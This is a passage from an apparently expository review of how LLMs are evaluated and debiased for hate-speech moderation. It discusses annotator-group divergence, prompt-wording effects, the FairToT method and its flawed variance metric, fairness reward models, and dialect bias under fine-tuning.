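divergence = Σ over the three outcomes s of P(s) × log[P(s) / Q(s)]

A value of zero means the group's differences follow the same distribution as everyone's. The results for Mistral 7B below are multiplied by 1,000.

| Annotators | SBIC | CREHate |
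|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| White women | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Non-white men | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Non-white women | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Mistral looks biased against non-white men on SBIC, but on CREHate they are the group closest to the average. The group with the lowest divergence also changed between datasets for most of the 11 models. It was white men for 9 models on SBIC and non-white men for 10 on CREHate.

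Urbinati and colleagues point to differences in the annotators and in how many people labelled each message, about 3 in SBIC and 27 in CREHate. The measure itself is a further complication, because a group that supplies most of the labels will resemble the whole almost automatically. The published table also has identical figures for two models on different corpora, which looks like a copying error. The study did not test any mitigation, but its results are a good reason not to choose one based on which groups seem worst off in a single corpus.

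### Which fixes have evidence behind them

The easiest fix is to change the prompt. Wang and Song found that adding a definition of hate speech did little to reduce the gaps between groups. Wang and colleagues tried fairness instructions on two related datasets. These made models more consistent when identities were swapped, but did not always narrow gaps in error rates.

Such tests need another control because wording unrelated to fairness can also change a model's decisions. When Hu reworded the instructions, the share of harmless requests that Llama 3.1 flagged on one benchmark fell from 97% to 49%. Swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" brought it down to 33%. Evaluators should therefore compare a fairness instruction with several neutral rewordings as well as the original prompt.

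*When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking improvement on several datasets. Its method, FairToT, puts different groups' names into the same sentence and measures how much the model's scores vary. If they vary too much, FairToT prompts the model again for new scores. On three hate-speech datasets, the variance fell to almost zero, for example from about 0.11 to 0.00007.

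However, the second prompt instructs the model to give all the versions nearly equal scores, and to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to those scores in turn. The variance of those three numbers is 0.000067, so the result mostly shows that the models followed the instruction. A model that gave every sentence the same score would do just as well. Ren and colleagues did not measure accuracy or false positives on harmless text.

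Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, ran a more convincing transfer test. They trained a small model to recognise biased reasoning, using answers to questions about stereotypes. They then applied it unchanged to comment moderation:

1. A language model reasons about a comment 32 times and reaches a decision each time.
2. The fairness model scores every step of the reasoning, and r is the average for one attempt.
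3. Each attempt gets a vote with a weight proportional to exp(r / 0.2), so an attempt that scores 0.93 counts about three times as much as one that scores 0.70.

On Civil Comments, the error-rate gap between comments about Christians and those about Muslims exceeded 60 points when all 32 votes counted equally. Weighting the votes cut the gap by more than 10 points and raised accuracy by about 4. Instructing the model to avoid bias also reduced bias in some cases but lowered accuracy considerably. The unweighted vote is a proper control, and the fairness model's training data contained no moderation decisions. But the gap remained very large, and only one of the three tests used abusive-language data. The other two concerned criminal reoffending and people's occupations.

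Neither experiment shows smaller gaps in both false positives and missed abuse across several independent corpora. FairToT covers several datasets but does not measure these gaps, and the fairness model reduces them on only one.

How well fine-tuning reduces bias can depend on the test format as well as the dataset. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026) trained models to associate the same traits with tweets in African American English and standard English. This reduced average bias when the prompt contained one tweet, but the improvement was inconsistent when it contained both versions. They measured stereotypes rather than abuse labels, but a site that puts several posts into one prompt to save money should also test its moderator with several posts per prompt.
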